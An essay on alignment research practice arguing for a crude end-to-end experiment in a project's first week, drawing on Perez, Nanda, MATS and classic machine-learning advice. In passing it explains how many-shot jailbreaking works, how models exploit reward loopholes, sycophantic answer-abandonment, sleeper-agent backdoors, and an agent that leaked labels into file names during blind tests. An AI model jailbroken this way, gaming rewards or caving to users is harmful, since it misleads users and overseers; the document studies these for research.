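# Getting a crude end-to-end result in the first week of an alignment project

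## What the advice says and where it comes from

Mentors in AI alignment often advise new researchers to run a rough version of their whole experiment, from first input to final plot, within days of starting a project. The advice is to spend time improving individual parts only if the rough result looks promising.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Empirical alignment researchers run experiments, now mostly on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known advocate of starting a project with a rough end-to-end run is Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The evidence for this approach is mostly testimony from Perez and other mentors about what has worked for them and the people they supervise.

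### The parts of an experiment

An experiment's pipeline is the full chain of steps from the inputs, through whatever the researcher does to the model, to a measurement, a comparison and a plot. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack on a model's safety training, is one example. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds one more harmful question at the end. In a study of this attack, the inputs are a set of harmful questions, and the researcher places the invented conversations in front of each one. In another project, the researcher might instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. For the measurement, a person or a second model judges whether each answer is harmful. The researcher then compares the share of harmful answers with and without the invented conversations, and plots how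 that share changes as the number of conversations grows.

A conscientious newcomer will want to finish these parts in order. They might collect and clean two thousand questions, write reusable code for assembling the prompts, check the second model's judgements against human ones, and draw the plot in week six. Each step is sensible on its own, but the newcomer will not know whether the attack works at all until week six, and may discover a fault in the judging only after weeks of work on the earlier parts.

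The rough version might use thirty questions, one model, a dozen invented conversations pasted in by hand, the researcher's own reading of the answers, and a chart with two bars. It takes a day or two. The result is unreliable, but it addresses the project's original question. Every part needs to be present, however poor, because thirty questions with no comparison would show only that the model sometimes answers harmful questions, not whether the attack has any effect.

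The many-shot jailbreaking project also started small. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, by John Hughes and Perez (January 2025), reports that a notebook with about 50 lines of code was enough to "de-risk" it. (A notebook is a document in which a researcher runs code piece by piece and sees each result immediately.) De-risking is these mentors' usual word for finding out early, and with little effort, whether an idea is likely to fail.

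### Ten weeks with a mentor

Much of this advice is for people who have very little time, such as fellows at MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley and London that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the latest round ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and fellows could expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. Other rounds last up to twelve weeks. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that round.

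A month of preparation therefore uses up four of the ten weeks and about four of the ten hours of guaranteed mentoring. The fellow spends those hours discussing plans because there are no results yet. MATS also traditionally asks fellows for a research plan halfway through and a presentation at the end, so someone who reads for the first month has about a week to test the plan before it is due. Fellows who show strong promise can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and roughly 80% of recent applicants got one. An extension can make up for some of the lost time, but applicants still need some work to show. Computing power seems to be a smaller worry, since MATS advertises $24,000 of it among the benefits of a place for summer 2027.

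In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a former MATS scholar attributes producing little in the programme partly to not having a project early on. The scholar also blames a reluctance to push things forward independently and time lost trying to fix a weakness in mathematics. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns the lack of a project more than the lack of a quick result, but the two problems are closely related in a programme this short.

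### What Perez asks of collaborators

Perez supervises outside researchers through MATS and a similar programme, the Astra Fellowship. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, published in February 2024, collects the advice he had been giving them and lists the criteria his strongest collaborators tend to meet, with a rough weight for each. Getting ideas to work quickly gets 70%, with 45 points for implementation speed and 25 for the ability to make things work, which includes diagnosing failures and choosing sensible next steps between meetings. Driving the project's direction gets 20%, split evenly between day-to-day decisions and larger questions about what is worth studying. Clear communication gets 5%, and the last 5% covers matters such as being a good teammate.

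Perez uses "implementation speed" to cover several skills. A collaborator who does well at it can design a minimal experiment to test an idea, and runs so many experiments that a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes is too short to discuss them all. They also write rougher code when that is faster, improve it once its faults start to slow the project down, and ask for help as soon as they notice they are going slowly. Designing a minimal experiment is the closest of these to getting a crude end-to-end result, and the others let a researcher get that result quickly.

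The weights are one supervisor's judgement about one kind of work, and Perez is explicit about the limits. They apply to highly experimental alignment research on language models. His examples include:

- scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check;
- adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave;
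- chain-of-thought faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually produced its answer;
- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it.

Perez excludes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network. He also adjusts the weights to the person's role. For a junior collaborator on a project he has already scoped, execution counts for more and direction for less, because Perez often sets the direction himself. The 70% figure therefore partly reflects this division of labour, and it doesn't directly apply to a newcomer working alone, who must also choose the question. Perez acknowledges this when he describes project selection as important but separate from his tips.

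Arthur Conmy, who mentors a MATS stream on interpretability, divides the work similarly. On the MATS page for summer 2026, Conmy calls fast execution highly important and says that steering a project is easier than teaching someone to execute fast from scratch. If so, it makes sense for mentors to choose people who already work fast.

The advice doesn't require newcomers to be fast already. Perez recalls being bad at implementation speed about six months into research, and thinks most people can become good or great on the criteria with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice. That is longer than any MATS round. A fellow in the first week is still learning to work quickly, which is one reason to make the first experiment very small.

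The January 2025 text is more practical. Hughes, an independent researcher whom Perez had mentored at MATS in 2023, wrote most of it, partly for new MATS scholars. Much of it concerns software tools, but Hughes and Perez also name two ways of working. In de-risk mode, a researcher answers the most pressing questions in quick notebooks, with little documentation and no thorough code review. In extended project mode, the researcher moves the work into structured, tested code that collaborators review, because by then a bug could mean repeating days or weeks of runs. Projects usually start in the first mode and move to the second once the idea has held up in early tests. Some start in the second, for instance when they need a lot of infrastructure before anything will run. Perez spends about 75% of his working time in de-risk mode.

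Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored around 60 MATS scholars, shared the text with his mentees. He commented beneath it that some of it doesn't apply to interpretability, where researchers often wait only a few minutes or even seconds between experiments and may spend almost an entire project in de-risk mode. So although Perez leaves interpretability out of his criteria, the habit of running quick, rough experiments is at least as strong there.

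### What "first week" stands for

"First week" summarizes several time limits that Perez and MATS give for different things, some shorter than a week and some longer. Neither says that every project must produce a result in seven days.

The tightest time targets apply to single experiments. As an example of doing really well, Perez describes discussing an idea with a collaborator one day and hearing the next day whether it worked. This requires an idea scoped well enough that no one needs to argue further about what to test. At the start of a new project, he recommends prototypes that take a day or less to run. Later, he wants frequently run experiments to finish within about 16 hours, so that the researcher can run them overnight and use the day to read the results and prepare the next run.

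In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), an interview with fellow alignment researchers Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, Perez added longer limits. He said that a loop of more than a day between experiments is already "pretty rough", since the overnight rhythm breaks down. A loop of more than a week is a red flag, and so is a month of setup before the first experiment can run. He makes exceptions for ideas as good as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses people's ratings of answers to train chatbots. It may have taken a capable team at OpenAI many person-months to set up, and he thinks an idea that good can justify that much work. By default, though, he thinks a researcher facing a month's delay should look for a simpler experiment that gives a similar signal.

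In the interview, Perez also suggests a week for testing a rival idea. If a junior researcher has doubts about the current project and another looks exciting, he recommends pausing the first, spending that week de-risking the second, and then deciding whether to continue with it. He contrasts his approach with reading about the field for a month before trying anything, a habit he has seen in many junior alignment researchers. He points out that some ideas can be tried with a fine-tuning run that takes only an hour.

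The closest thing to a one-week rule is in the MATS timetable. Fellows in the stream led by Anthropic's researchers first hear mentors pitch projects. MATS then gives them "~1 week to derisk and trial projects" before they submit their preferences, and they receive their assignments from week two. The MATS page for the summer round describes the same arrangement and names Perez among those who pitch. However, this week is meant to help fellows choose a project, and MATS does not ask for a finished plot at the end of it. Some streams don't spend the week on experiments. In one on agent foundations, a largely mathematical and philosophical field, the mentor and fellows aim to settle on a topic by week two through discussion.

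Given the limits, a rough result in the first week is a reasonable target for projects where one test takes about a day, but not for those where it takes a week. With day-long tests, the researcher has time to write the code, make a first attempt that fails for some silly reason, and learn something from a second.

### Older versions of the idea

Software developers have long built quick prototypes before committing to a design. The best-known kind is the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that people can use. *Part II. Build a Working Pipeline*, from an O'Reilly guide to machine-learning products, recommends that developers reach this stage as soon as possible, because training and evaluating models takes so long that going in the wrong direction wastes a lot of time.

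Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, had been teaching students something similar. His lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, contrast "careful design" with "build-and-fix". A careful designer spends a long time choosing the right features, data and architecture, then implements them and hopes the system works. Someone using build-and-fix makes a quick and dirty version, finds out what is wrong with it and fixes that. Ng's argument for build-and-fix is that people usually cannot tell in advance which parts of a system will need work.

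Ng illustrates this with an invented face-recognition system that is right 85% of the time. Its stages include removing the background, finding the face and locating the eyes. He replaces the output of each stage in turn with the correct answer, keeping the earlier corrections in place, and measures the whole system's accuracy each time. Perfect background removal raises it to only 85.1%. Perfect face detection then raises it to 91%, and perfect eye location to 95%. A team that began by perfecting background removal would have gained only a tenth of a percentage point, and it could not have known this without a complete system to measure.

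Ng (2018) later added timescales to the advice in *Machine Learning Yearning*, telling readers to build and train a basic system "perhaps in just a few days" and, for a brand-new application, to choose test data and a measure of success in less than a week. He writes that even with long experience of spam filters, he would struggle to pick the best direction for a new one at the outset. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville had given the same advice by 2016 in the standard textbook *Deep Learning*. In the chapter *Practical Methodology*, they tell readers to set up a working end-to-end pipeline, including performance measurement, as soon as possible. A lecturer at Princeton University taught a version of the advice, crediting both Ng and the textbook, and told students that the first system has "no need to be perfect".

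Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recommends the same kind of skeleton for a different reason, which is to make sure the code is correct. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2019) warns that faulty training code often fails silently. A programmer who mirrors the training images but forgets to mirror their labels may see no error message, only a network that performs slightly worse than it should. So Karpathy first spends hours looking through the data, and then builds a complete training and evaluation pipeline around a model too simple to get wrong. Before adding anything, he runs checks such as blanking out the inputs to confirm that the model does worse without them, and confirming that a model can learn a batch of as few as two examples perfectly. He accepts that this takes time, and writes that a "fast and furious" approach to training neural networks does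 not work. His advice therefore supports building the whole pipeline early, but not hurrying through it.

In a footnote in his book, Ng limits his advice to people who want to build applications rather than publish academic papers, and he had already warned in the lecture that it may be bad advice for anyone trying to invent new learning algorithms. Someone building a spam filter knows what success looks like before starting, whereas an alignment researcher may still be working out what to measure. Perez still applies the approach to research. Perez cites as precedent a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose strategy of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible was meant for research.

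## The case for a rough result first

One reason to test early is that it is hard to predict which ideas will work. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez writes that there are often many reasonable things to try, and that the fifth or the twentieth may be the first to succeed. Researchers therefore need to make many attempts, so each one has to be quick. With language models, a single message typed on a phone can be enough to show whether a model does something at all. Perez thinks researchers who always look for the quickest test can learn at least ten times as much per hour as they would by launching a large training run to find out, though he gives no measurement to support this.

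Neel Nanda similarly advises interpretability researchers to rank experiments by how much information they yield per unit of time. Early in a project, it is hard to judge which experiment will be most informative but fairly easy to guess how long each will take, so in practice this mostly means doing the quick ones first. Nanda also tells researchers to fail fast by asking how they could find out as soon as possible that a direction is doomed, working out what they would confidently predict if the idea were right, and testing that crudely. Extra staff can't fully replace this speed, because each result determines what to ask next, so the rounds have to happen in sequence. Nanda accepts that researchers working this way will believe some false things for a while, but expects a fast supply of varied evidence to correct those beliefs, provided the researchers keep trying to disprove them.

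A rough result also helps other people give better advice. Perez gives the example of testing whether models can tell that they are being evaluated. Whether such a project is worthwhile depends on details that are hard to discuss in the abstract, so he runs about a day of experiments, writes up the results and the motivation, and sends the write-up to colleagues. Their reactions help him decide whether to continue.

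### Six ways to try an idea, cheapest first

Perez has a fixed order of steps for getting a model to do something new, and says to skip one only for a very strong reason.

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to several models in an ordinary chat window, rewriting the prompt as mistakes appear. This takes perhaps an hour and no code. It shows whether the behaviour occurs at all, and how many of the failures came from unclear instructions.
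2. Write between one and ten ideal answers by hand and put them in the prompt. If the model now succeeds, it had the ability and had misunderstood the request.
3. Find a source of labelled examples and put in as many as the prompt will hold. The researcher now needs data, and every query costs more, but can see whether extra examples keep helping.
4. Use best-of-N sampling, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one that a scorer rates highest. It multiplies the cost of sampling by N but needs no training and little tuning. Perez calls an N of 8 "alright" and 100 "great". The winners show how good the model's answers can already get, and what the scorer likes.
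5. Fine-tune the model on good examples. This brings in settings such as the learning rate, and a need to check that the model has learned anything. On a question with two possible answers, pure guessing gives a loss (the standard measure of error) of −log(0.5), or about 0.69, so the loss on unseen questions should fall below that.
6. Use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Perez treats this as a last resort because the runs are slow and expensive and the code is complicated.

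The quick steps help predict the results of the slower ones. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's text recommends much the same order and points out that examples in a prompt give a sense of what training on them would do. Perez once wanted to train models on people's written comments instead of their ratings. He first spent a day or two checking whether a model could use such comments in its prompt. It seemed to, so he developed the training method.

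The order matters most for the last step. Boyd Kane, a MATS fellow from January to March 2026, writes in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026) that the programme budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week, but a few fellows running reinforcement learning experiments spent more than $40,000 in three months. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the same commenter advises training on at least 1,000 examples before giving up on an idea, since researchers learn little from smaller runs.

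### Finding a bad reward without training on it

In Perez's workflow, best-of-N is also a way to check a reward function before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose a researcher wants to train a model to write better summaries, using a second model's score from 0 to 10 as the reward. The researcher takes 50 articles, has the first model write 100 summaries of each, scores them all with the second, and reads the highest-scoring summary of each article. If these summaries are padded, or open by praising the article, the scorer is rewarding faults that the model would have learned in training. The check takes an afternoon and very little code.

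Best-of-N samples answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ to a prompt *x* and returns the one with the largest reward *r*(*x*, *yᵢ*). The reward therefore only ranks answers that the unchanged model already gives (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Reinforcement learning also favours high-reward answers, but it changes the model, usually while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that best-of-N can become equivalent to this kind of reinforcement learning in the limit.

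Picking the highest-scoring of N summaries carries a risk similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most. The top score is more likely to be an overestimate, and sampling more summaries makes this worse. With a flawed reward, true quality typically rises at first as N grows and then falls. A researcher can look for the point where it starts to fall by reading the top-scoring summaries at N = 1, 4, 16 and 64. If the scores keep rising while the summaries get worse, the reward needs fixing.

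Finding no fault in a best-of-N test is weaker evidence than finding one. A fault that appears in one answer in a thousand has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 draws for a prompt, but reinforcement learning samples far more answers and reinforces any trick that raises the reward. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of a model's answers exploited one. Models that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach that threshold sooner, and a model that rarely cheated at first could discover a loophole and quickly come to rely on it. The study did not test best-of-N, but its results suggest that sampling from a model before reinforcement learning cannot show that a reward is safe to train on, even though it can expose a bad one.

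### Keeping the loop short

Perez thinks it is almost never worth letting frequent experiments run past his overnight limit of about 16 hours. To stay under it, he suggests using a smaller model, shortening the prompts and answers, and cutting the test set to 1,000 examples or even 300. He bases the lower figure on his work on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, where some experiments needed at least 300 examples to show a clean trend. He regards 1,000 as "pretty safe".

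Researchers with enough hardware can now get more than one result a day. Kane first left runs going overnight, then noticed that 32 graphics processors provide as much computing in half an hour as two do in eight hours. Results then came back within the working day, and progress was much faster.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, have shortened the wait further. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos recalls that he used to have to build a clumsy first test himself or ask a student to do it. Now he can get a first answer with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and "a few days of GPU time".

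Checking the work has not sped up as much. Kane could supervise two agents on separate experiments, but when Kane tried four, all four experiments had serious logical flaws. Kane also often asked Claude to have other agents compare two datasets blind and guess which behaviour one of them showed, but Claude frequently put the behaviour's name in the file name.

Quick notebook code is fragile even when a person writes it, which affects when to leave de-risk mode. In that mode, Hughes and Perez are happy for researchers to copy and paste whole notebooks. Their cues for switching to extended project mode are a promising early result and a project that is growing to involve more people or a lot of computing. Rewriting the notebook at that point often uncovers bugs, such as those caused by running cells out of order.

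De-risk mode still involves some planning. For both modes, Hughes and Perez recommend a written project plan, and before each experiment they ask what result they expect, whether learning it would be useful, and whether they are changing too many things at once.

### An invented first week

Suppose a new fellow has one model, a notebook and five days to find out whether the model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees.

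On Monday the fellow spends an hour in a chat window, asking factual questions and then objecting to the answers. The model sometimes changes its answer, so the idea passes its first test. The fellow then writes 50 questions with short answers, such as the capital of Australia, and a plausible wrong answer to each. In one condition, the user will reply, "I think the answer is Sydney. Please answer again." In the other, the user will write only, "Please answer again." The fellow also writes down a plan to drop the idea if the gap between the conditions is less than ten percentage points.

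The second condition is needed because models sometimes change an answer even when nobody has disagreed. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models to tell genuine hotel reviews from fabricated ones. A neutral "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of their answers, and open disagreement changed between 15% and 34%.

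On Tuesday the fellow writes about 40 lines of code. The model answers 46 of the 50 questions correctly, and the code replays those 46 conversations with each of the two replies. The grader marks a response correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, and by that measure the model never changes its answer. This contradicts Monday's chats, so the fellow reads ten responses. One is "You're right, it isn't Canberra, it's Sydney," which the grader marked correct because it contains "Canberra". The fellow tells the model, in both conditions, to put its final answer alone on the last line, and changes the grader to read only that line.

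On Wednesday the fellow gets the first real numbers by collecting five responses per question in each condition. A model that abandons the correct answer a fifth of the time may look perfectly steady if the code records only its most likely response. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, took 20 samples per question for this reason. The fellow's model abandons the correct answer in 53 of 230 responses when the user disagrees, and in 9 of 230 when the user does not.

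On Thursday the fellow reads all 62 of those responses. Twelve come from two bad questions, one about the longest river in the world, which geographers dispute, and one about the number of Saturn's moons, which astronomers keep revising. Without those questions, the rates are 44 in 220 and 6 in 220, or 20% and about 3%. The fellow plots the two rates as a bar chart.

A comparison with published work shows that nearly every part of this experiment is a stand-in for something better. The largest study in the table, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), also compared each conversation with a copy that left out the user's objection.

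| Part | The fellow's version | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 facts, written by hand | 240 moral dilemmas and a set of arithmetic problems (Huang and Zhang) |
| Models | One | Eleven (Huang and Zhang) |
| User's reply | One wording | Nine wordings (Huang and Zhang) |
| Responses per question | Five | Twenty (Gupta and colleagues) |
| Grader | Matches the last line; the fellow reads the changed answers | For free-form answers, a second model checked against four people (Gupta and colleagues) |

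Using only one wording is probably the most serious shortcut. Gupta and colleagues found that when the user named a particular answer, as the fellow's user does, the share of responses that agreed with the user rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. A milder objection might have produced a much smaller effect. Fifty questions is also well below Perez's minimum of 300, so the 20% could be noticeably wrong from sampling error alone. Neither problem matters much yet, because the fellow is only asking whether there is a large effect to study.

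On Friday the fellow decides what to do next. The gap is 17 points, so by Monday's rule the idea survives. However, Huang and Zhang have already run about 760,000 of these replayed conversations, and a tidier version of the same chart would add little. They also point out that a simple count of changed answers doesn't separate models that give in from models that correct a real mistake. The fellow therefore proposes to the mentor that they test whether telling a model to recheck its working protects its correct answers without also making it stick to wrong ones. This will require questions the model gets wrong, and it can start with another hour in the chat window. The code stays in its notebook because the new question has not yet passed a rough test.

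If the two bars had been the same height, the fellow would have checked the responses for another fault like Tuesday's and then moved to a different idea, with most of the programme left.

### Perez's own examples

Perez supports the approach with examples from his own projects. In one, he was building tests of whether models would express undesirable goals, such as a wish for power. He wrote some questions by hand and sent them to Surge, a data-labelling company, whose contractors wrote more. Each round took about a week, and the task was harder to explain than he had expected. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the questions instead. By the end of the weekend he had working tests, and the method could produce hundreds. The result was so much more promising than his main project at the time that he switched projects.

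The work became *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a paper with 63 authors that first appeared in 2022. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Perez and his co-authors found that models' tendency to adopt a user's stated view grows with model size and with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gupta and colleagues credit the paper with first documenting this tendency at scale, so the invented fellow's question traces back to that weekend. The weekend settled which method to use, and a lot of work by other people followed.

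An earlier example comes from Perez's internship at DeepMind with the researcher Geoffrey Irving. They wanted hard questions that people don't know the answers to, for testing scalable oversight. Perez searched collections of real Google queries, but most were too plainly factual, and he tried increasingly complicated ways of filtering them. A colleague asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model, and right after the meeting sent him some samples, which Perez thought were excellent. The project changed direction that week and eventually led to a paper on using one language model to find inputs that make another misbehave.

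The third example is the short notebook behind many-shot jailbreaking. Hughes and Perez mention it but don't explain what it measured or how long it took to write.

These are all successes that Perez recalls in support of his own advice, and he does not say how many other weekends led nowhere. The first two also happened in the middle of projects, after he had learned from slower methods what he needed. Balesni suggested in the interview that a researcher has to struggle with a problem before appreciating a shortcut. Perez replied that people could reach such solutions faster than he did, and that when he now sees someone doing a task by hand, his instinct is to tell them to try it with a language model.

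## The case for choosing and designing carefully first

A rough test can show that an idea works without showing that it is worth working on. Researchers who favour a slower start also point out that experiments can't answer every question, and that someone in a hurry may measure the wrong thing.

### Quick tests and easy questions

Perez finds projects in two ways. Working top-down, he starts with a problem he wants to solve and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he pursues a technique that seems to work and figures out along the way which problem it might help with. He often mixes the two. His team chose adversarial robustness top-down, because he expected successful attacks on models to do serious harm before long. The team then used early results to guide its choice among training a model to resist attacks, monitoring it in use and looking at its internals. He thinks alignment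 researchers underrate the bottom-up approach.

One commenter on the interview strongly objected to holding Perez up as an example of how to choose good projects. They summed up his method as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. They expected this to produce publications reliably but change almost nothing, because someone else would probably have done something similar anyway.

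This is plausible because if one person can test an idea in a day, so can many others, and a researcher who keeps whichever ideas give an early signal will end up with many that are quick to test. Kane, the MATS fellow from early 2026, twice nearly pursued a good idea that other people were already working on, and found out only by chatting with other fellows at dinner. No experiment would have revealed the overlap. Perez talks for 30 minutes with anyone who seems to be doing the same work as him. He says the other group is almost always solving a somewhat different problem, and that if it isn't, the two should join forces or one should move on.

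Perez answered the criticism by telling people to ignore his advice on choosing projects if they don't like his research. He likes the approach because he thinks some existing research agendas are at least somewhat promising and have too few people working on them. A fast, capable team could, for example, double the amount of good work on one of these agendas, which would make its project valuable even if it weren't original. He conceded that the approach is wrong for anyone who finds the existing agendas unpromising or thinks they already get more work than they deserve. He guessed that he and his critic disagree about whether alignment is mainly short of ideas or of people to execute them.

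That seems right to me as a description of the dispute, but it doesn't settle it.

 The commenter named no project that others would have done anyway, and Perez did not name the agendas he thinks are short of people.

The better approach may also change over time. Around the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, few alignment researchers worked on language models, and Perez recalls that a day of trying things achieved much more than a day of reasoning from first principles. He expects a similar opportunity whenever a clearly more capable generation of models appears. The easy discoveries run out as more people work on an area, and coding agents probably speed this up because they make quick tests take less work for everyone.

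Perez concedes that a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks that their own is well motivated. Sleight asked whether Perez could work this way only because he has good intuitions about alignment. Perez called the question fair and said that he doesn't consider his intuitions especially strong, but that being around colleagues at Anthropic draws him towards interesting problems. A newcomer working alone has no such colleagues. The quick approach therefore still depends on someone having thought about which problems matter, and at MATS that person is often the mentor.

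### Questions that experiments can't answer

Running a model can't resolve all of the uncertainty at the start of a project. Perez gives the example of model organisms of misalignment, which are deliberately faulty models. Before building one, the team has to decide exactly which failure it wants to demonstrate and why a scientist or a policymaker would care. For a demonstration aimed at policymakers, Perez suggests talking to people who know policymakers well.

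Perez's main example is the sleeper agents project, in which he and his colleagues trained models to hide a bad behaviour until a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove it. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the project, spent a week thinking about which model organisms they should demonstrate, and Perez says this is partly how they arrived at sleeper agents. Perez also counts AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, among the projects that need a lot of conceptual work.

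A second exception is fields where other people have already done a lot of work. Perez would tell a collaborator working on attacks against image models to spend more time reading past papers. Early on, he spent a month reading prior work before choosing a project. He largely gave that up because so little of it seemed relevant to alignment, but later found that work on adversarial robustness was very relevant. He now recommends some quick reading before entering any new area. He would follow up on anything good he found in a day of reading, because he can learn from other people's results without doing the work himself, and would otherwise move on to experiments.

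Some experiments have no quick first version. Perez's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he exempts from his limit on setup time. One difficulty was implementing the algorithm correctly. Balesni asked how anyone could tell an implementation was correct without a working one to compare it with, and Perez agreed that this was hard. A hurried version would have had the same problem, since a poor result could have come from a bug.

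These exceptions are narrower than they may look. Hubinger spent a week thinking, whereas Perez has seen junior researchers spend one to three months deciding what to do. Setup also gets easier over time. Perez's outside collaborators found fine-tuning difficult until OpenAI offered a service that did it with a single function call and chose reasonable settings for them. An experiment that needed a month of preparation two years ago may need an afternoon now, so it makes sense to check how long setup would take before ruling out a rough version.

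### Measuring the wrong thing

In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, describes working as a data scientist at a startup that tested many changes to its sign-up pages. Occasionally a change moved the click-through rate by about 10%. He later discovered that the company's servers slowed down several times a day, and that a 300-millisecond delay cut click-through by 30%. Delays of several seconds cut it by more than 80%. If the effect of small delays is roughly proportional, a new page that loaded a tenth of a second more slowly would have lost about 10% of its clicks for that reason alone, and the team could easily have blamed the design.

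In a comment collected in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, Wentworth writes that he assumes by default that researchers who publish empirical machine-learning papers are not measuring what they think they are.

The invented fellow from the previous section could make a similar mistake by ignoring Huang and Zhang's warning about simple counts of changed answers. Suppose the fellow wants an instruction that stops the model from giving in to users, and decides in the first week to judge each instruction by how many answers the model changes when the user objects. The fellow asks 100 questions, and the model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The user objects every time, suggesting a wrong answer where the model was right and the correct answer where it was wrong. The fellow then repeats the test with an instruction to be confident.

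| | No instruction | "Be confident in your answers" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned, out of 80 | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 20 | 12 | 2 |
| All changed answers | 28 | 14 |
| Right answers at the end | 76 | 70 |

The instruction has mostly made the model less likely to change its answers, even wrong ones, and the model now finishes with six fewer right answers. But the fellow measures the problem by counting changed answers, and that count has halved. A fellow who spent the next two months pushing the count lower would probably lose more right answers.

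An early run of the whole pipeline catches some measurement faults, such as the fellow's broken grader. But it could not have exposed this one, because the first week's test used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the model had no mistakes to correct. The fellow had to think about what the number was supposed to represent. That might take an hour, and it helps to list everything else that could make the number go down.

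### Twenty attempts and one lucky result

Perez points out that the twentieth idea a researcher tries may be the first to work, but its good result may also be due to chance.

Suppose the model abandons a correct answer 20% of the time, and the fellow tries 20 different instructions, none of which has any effect, collecting one response to each of 50 questions per instruction. On average the model will abandon 10 of the 50 answers. If the responses are independent, the chance of seeing 5 or fewer is about 4.8% for any one instruction, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is 1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰, or about 63%. So the fellow will more likely than not find an instruction that seems to cut the problem in half, and if the fellow reports only that one, nobody else will know about the other 19.

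The fellow can easily remedy this by running the winning instruction once on 200 new questions. If the instruction has no effect, the chance that the rate again comes out at 10% or lower is less than one in a thousand.

Large effects are much less likely to be due to luck. If the best of the 20 instructions had left only 1 abandoned answer in 50, the chance of at least one of 20 useless instructions doing that well would be about 0.4%. This is a good reason to use rough tests to look for big differences and to distrust them on small ones.

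Neel Nanda thinks researchers are often far too trusting of their own results. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. Often he can see a simple, boring explanation for their results that they never tested. The figure is his impression, not a count, but it comes from one of the strongest advocates of moving fast.

### Different standards at different stages

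In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda reconciles the two by dividing a project into stages. A researcher first chooses a problem, then explores it solely to gain information. In the next stage, which Nanda calls understanding, the researcher gathers evidence for and against specific hypotheses. In the last stage, distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and makes a case for each that would persuade a sceptical reader.

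A crude end-to-end result belongs to the exploration stage, when Nanda is happy for people to study a single prompt in depth or follow a hunch. Once they are testing a hypothesis, he wants strong baselines, a search for other explanations, and numbers where possible. If they have to rely on individual examples, they should draw them at random, because it is easy to pick flattering ones without noticing. He makes an exception for claims that something exists, where one good example is enough. The write-up has to meet a higher standard still, since readers are more sceptical than the author and haven't seen all the same evidence.

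This also gives Nanda an answer to people who want a careful design from the first day. Early in a project, researchers often don't know what the right question is. He gives the example of starting with what changes inside a language model when developers fine-tune it for chat. After some exploring, that might become a question precise enough to test, such as whether the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, when it is normal to have neither while still exploring.

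The stages guard against being misled by lucky results, provided researchers collect new evidence each time they move to the next one. The fellow who carries the winning instruction straight into a paper has skipped a stage. Nanda warns against moving on as soon as a plausible hypothesis appears, and suggests that researchers should usually place most of their confidence in "something I haven't thought of yet". The stages help less with a badly chosen measure, because a second, larger experiment that also counts changed answers will confirm the first.

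### A two-page plan and a longer trial

Other people can often spot a bad measure or an unimportant question quickly if they have something to read. Perez writes a document of about two pages covering the problem, why it matters, a possible solution, and the experiments he would run. He sends it to people whose views on AI safety he respects and to people who know how hard the experiments would be. He says the most useful comment at this stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful. He singles out Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as good at this kind of feedback.

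For some newcomers, writing up an idea may be an easier way to test it than running an experiment. Perez remembers that experiments took him a lot of effort early on because he was still learning to code, while talking to people and writing a two-page version of another idea took little extra effort each week. A researcher can also ask some of the critics' questions alone. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, based on a conversation with the former MATS scholar Dane Sherburn, includes the question of whether there is a believable story in which the project reduces the risk from AI. Another question is whether any result one can imagine would change one's mind, since otherwise even a one-day experiment is not worth running.

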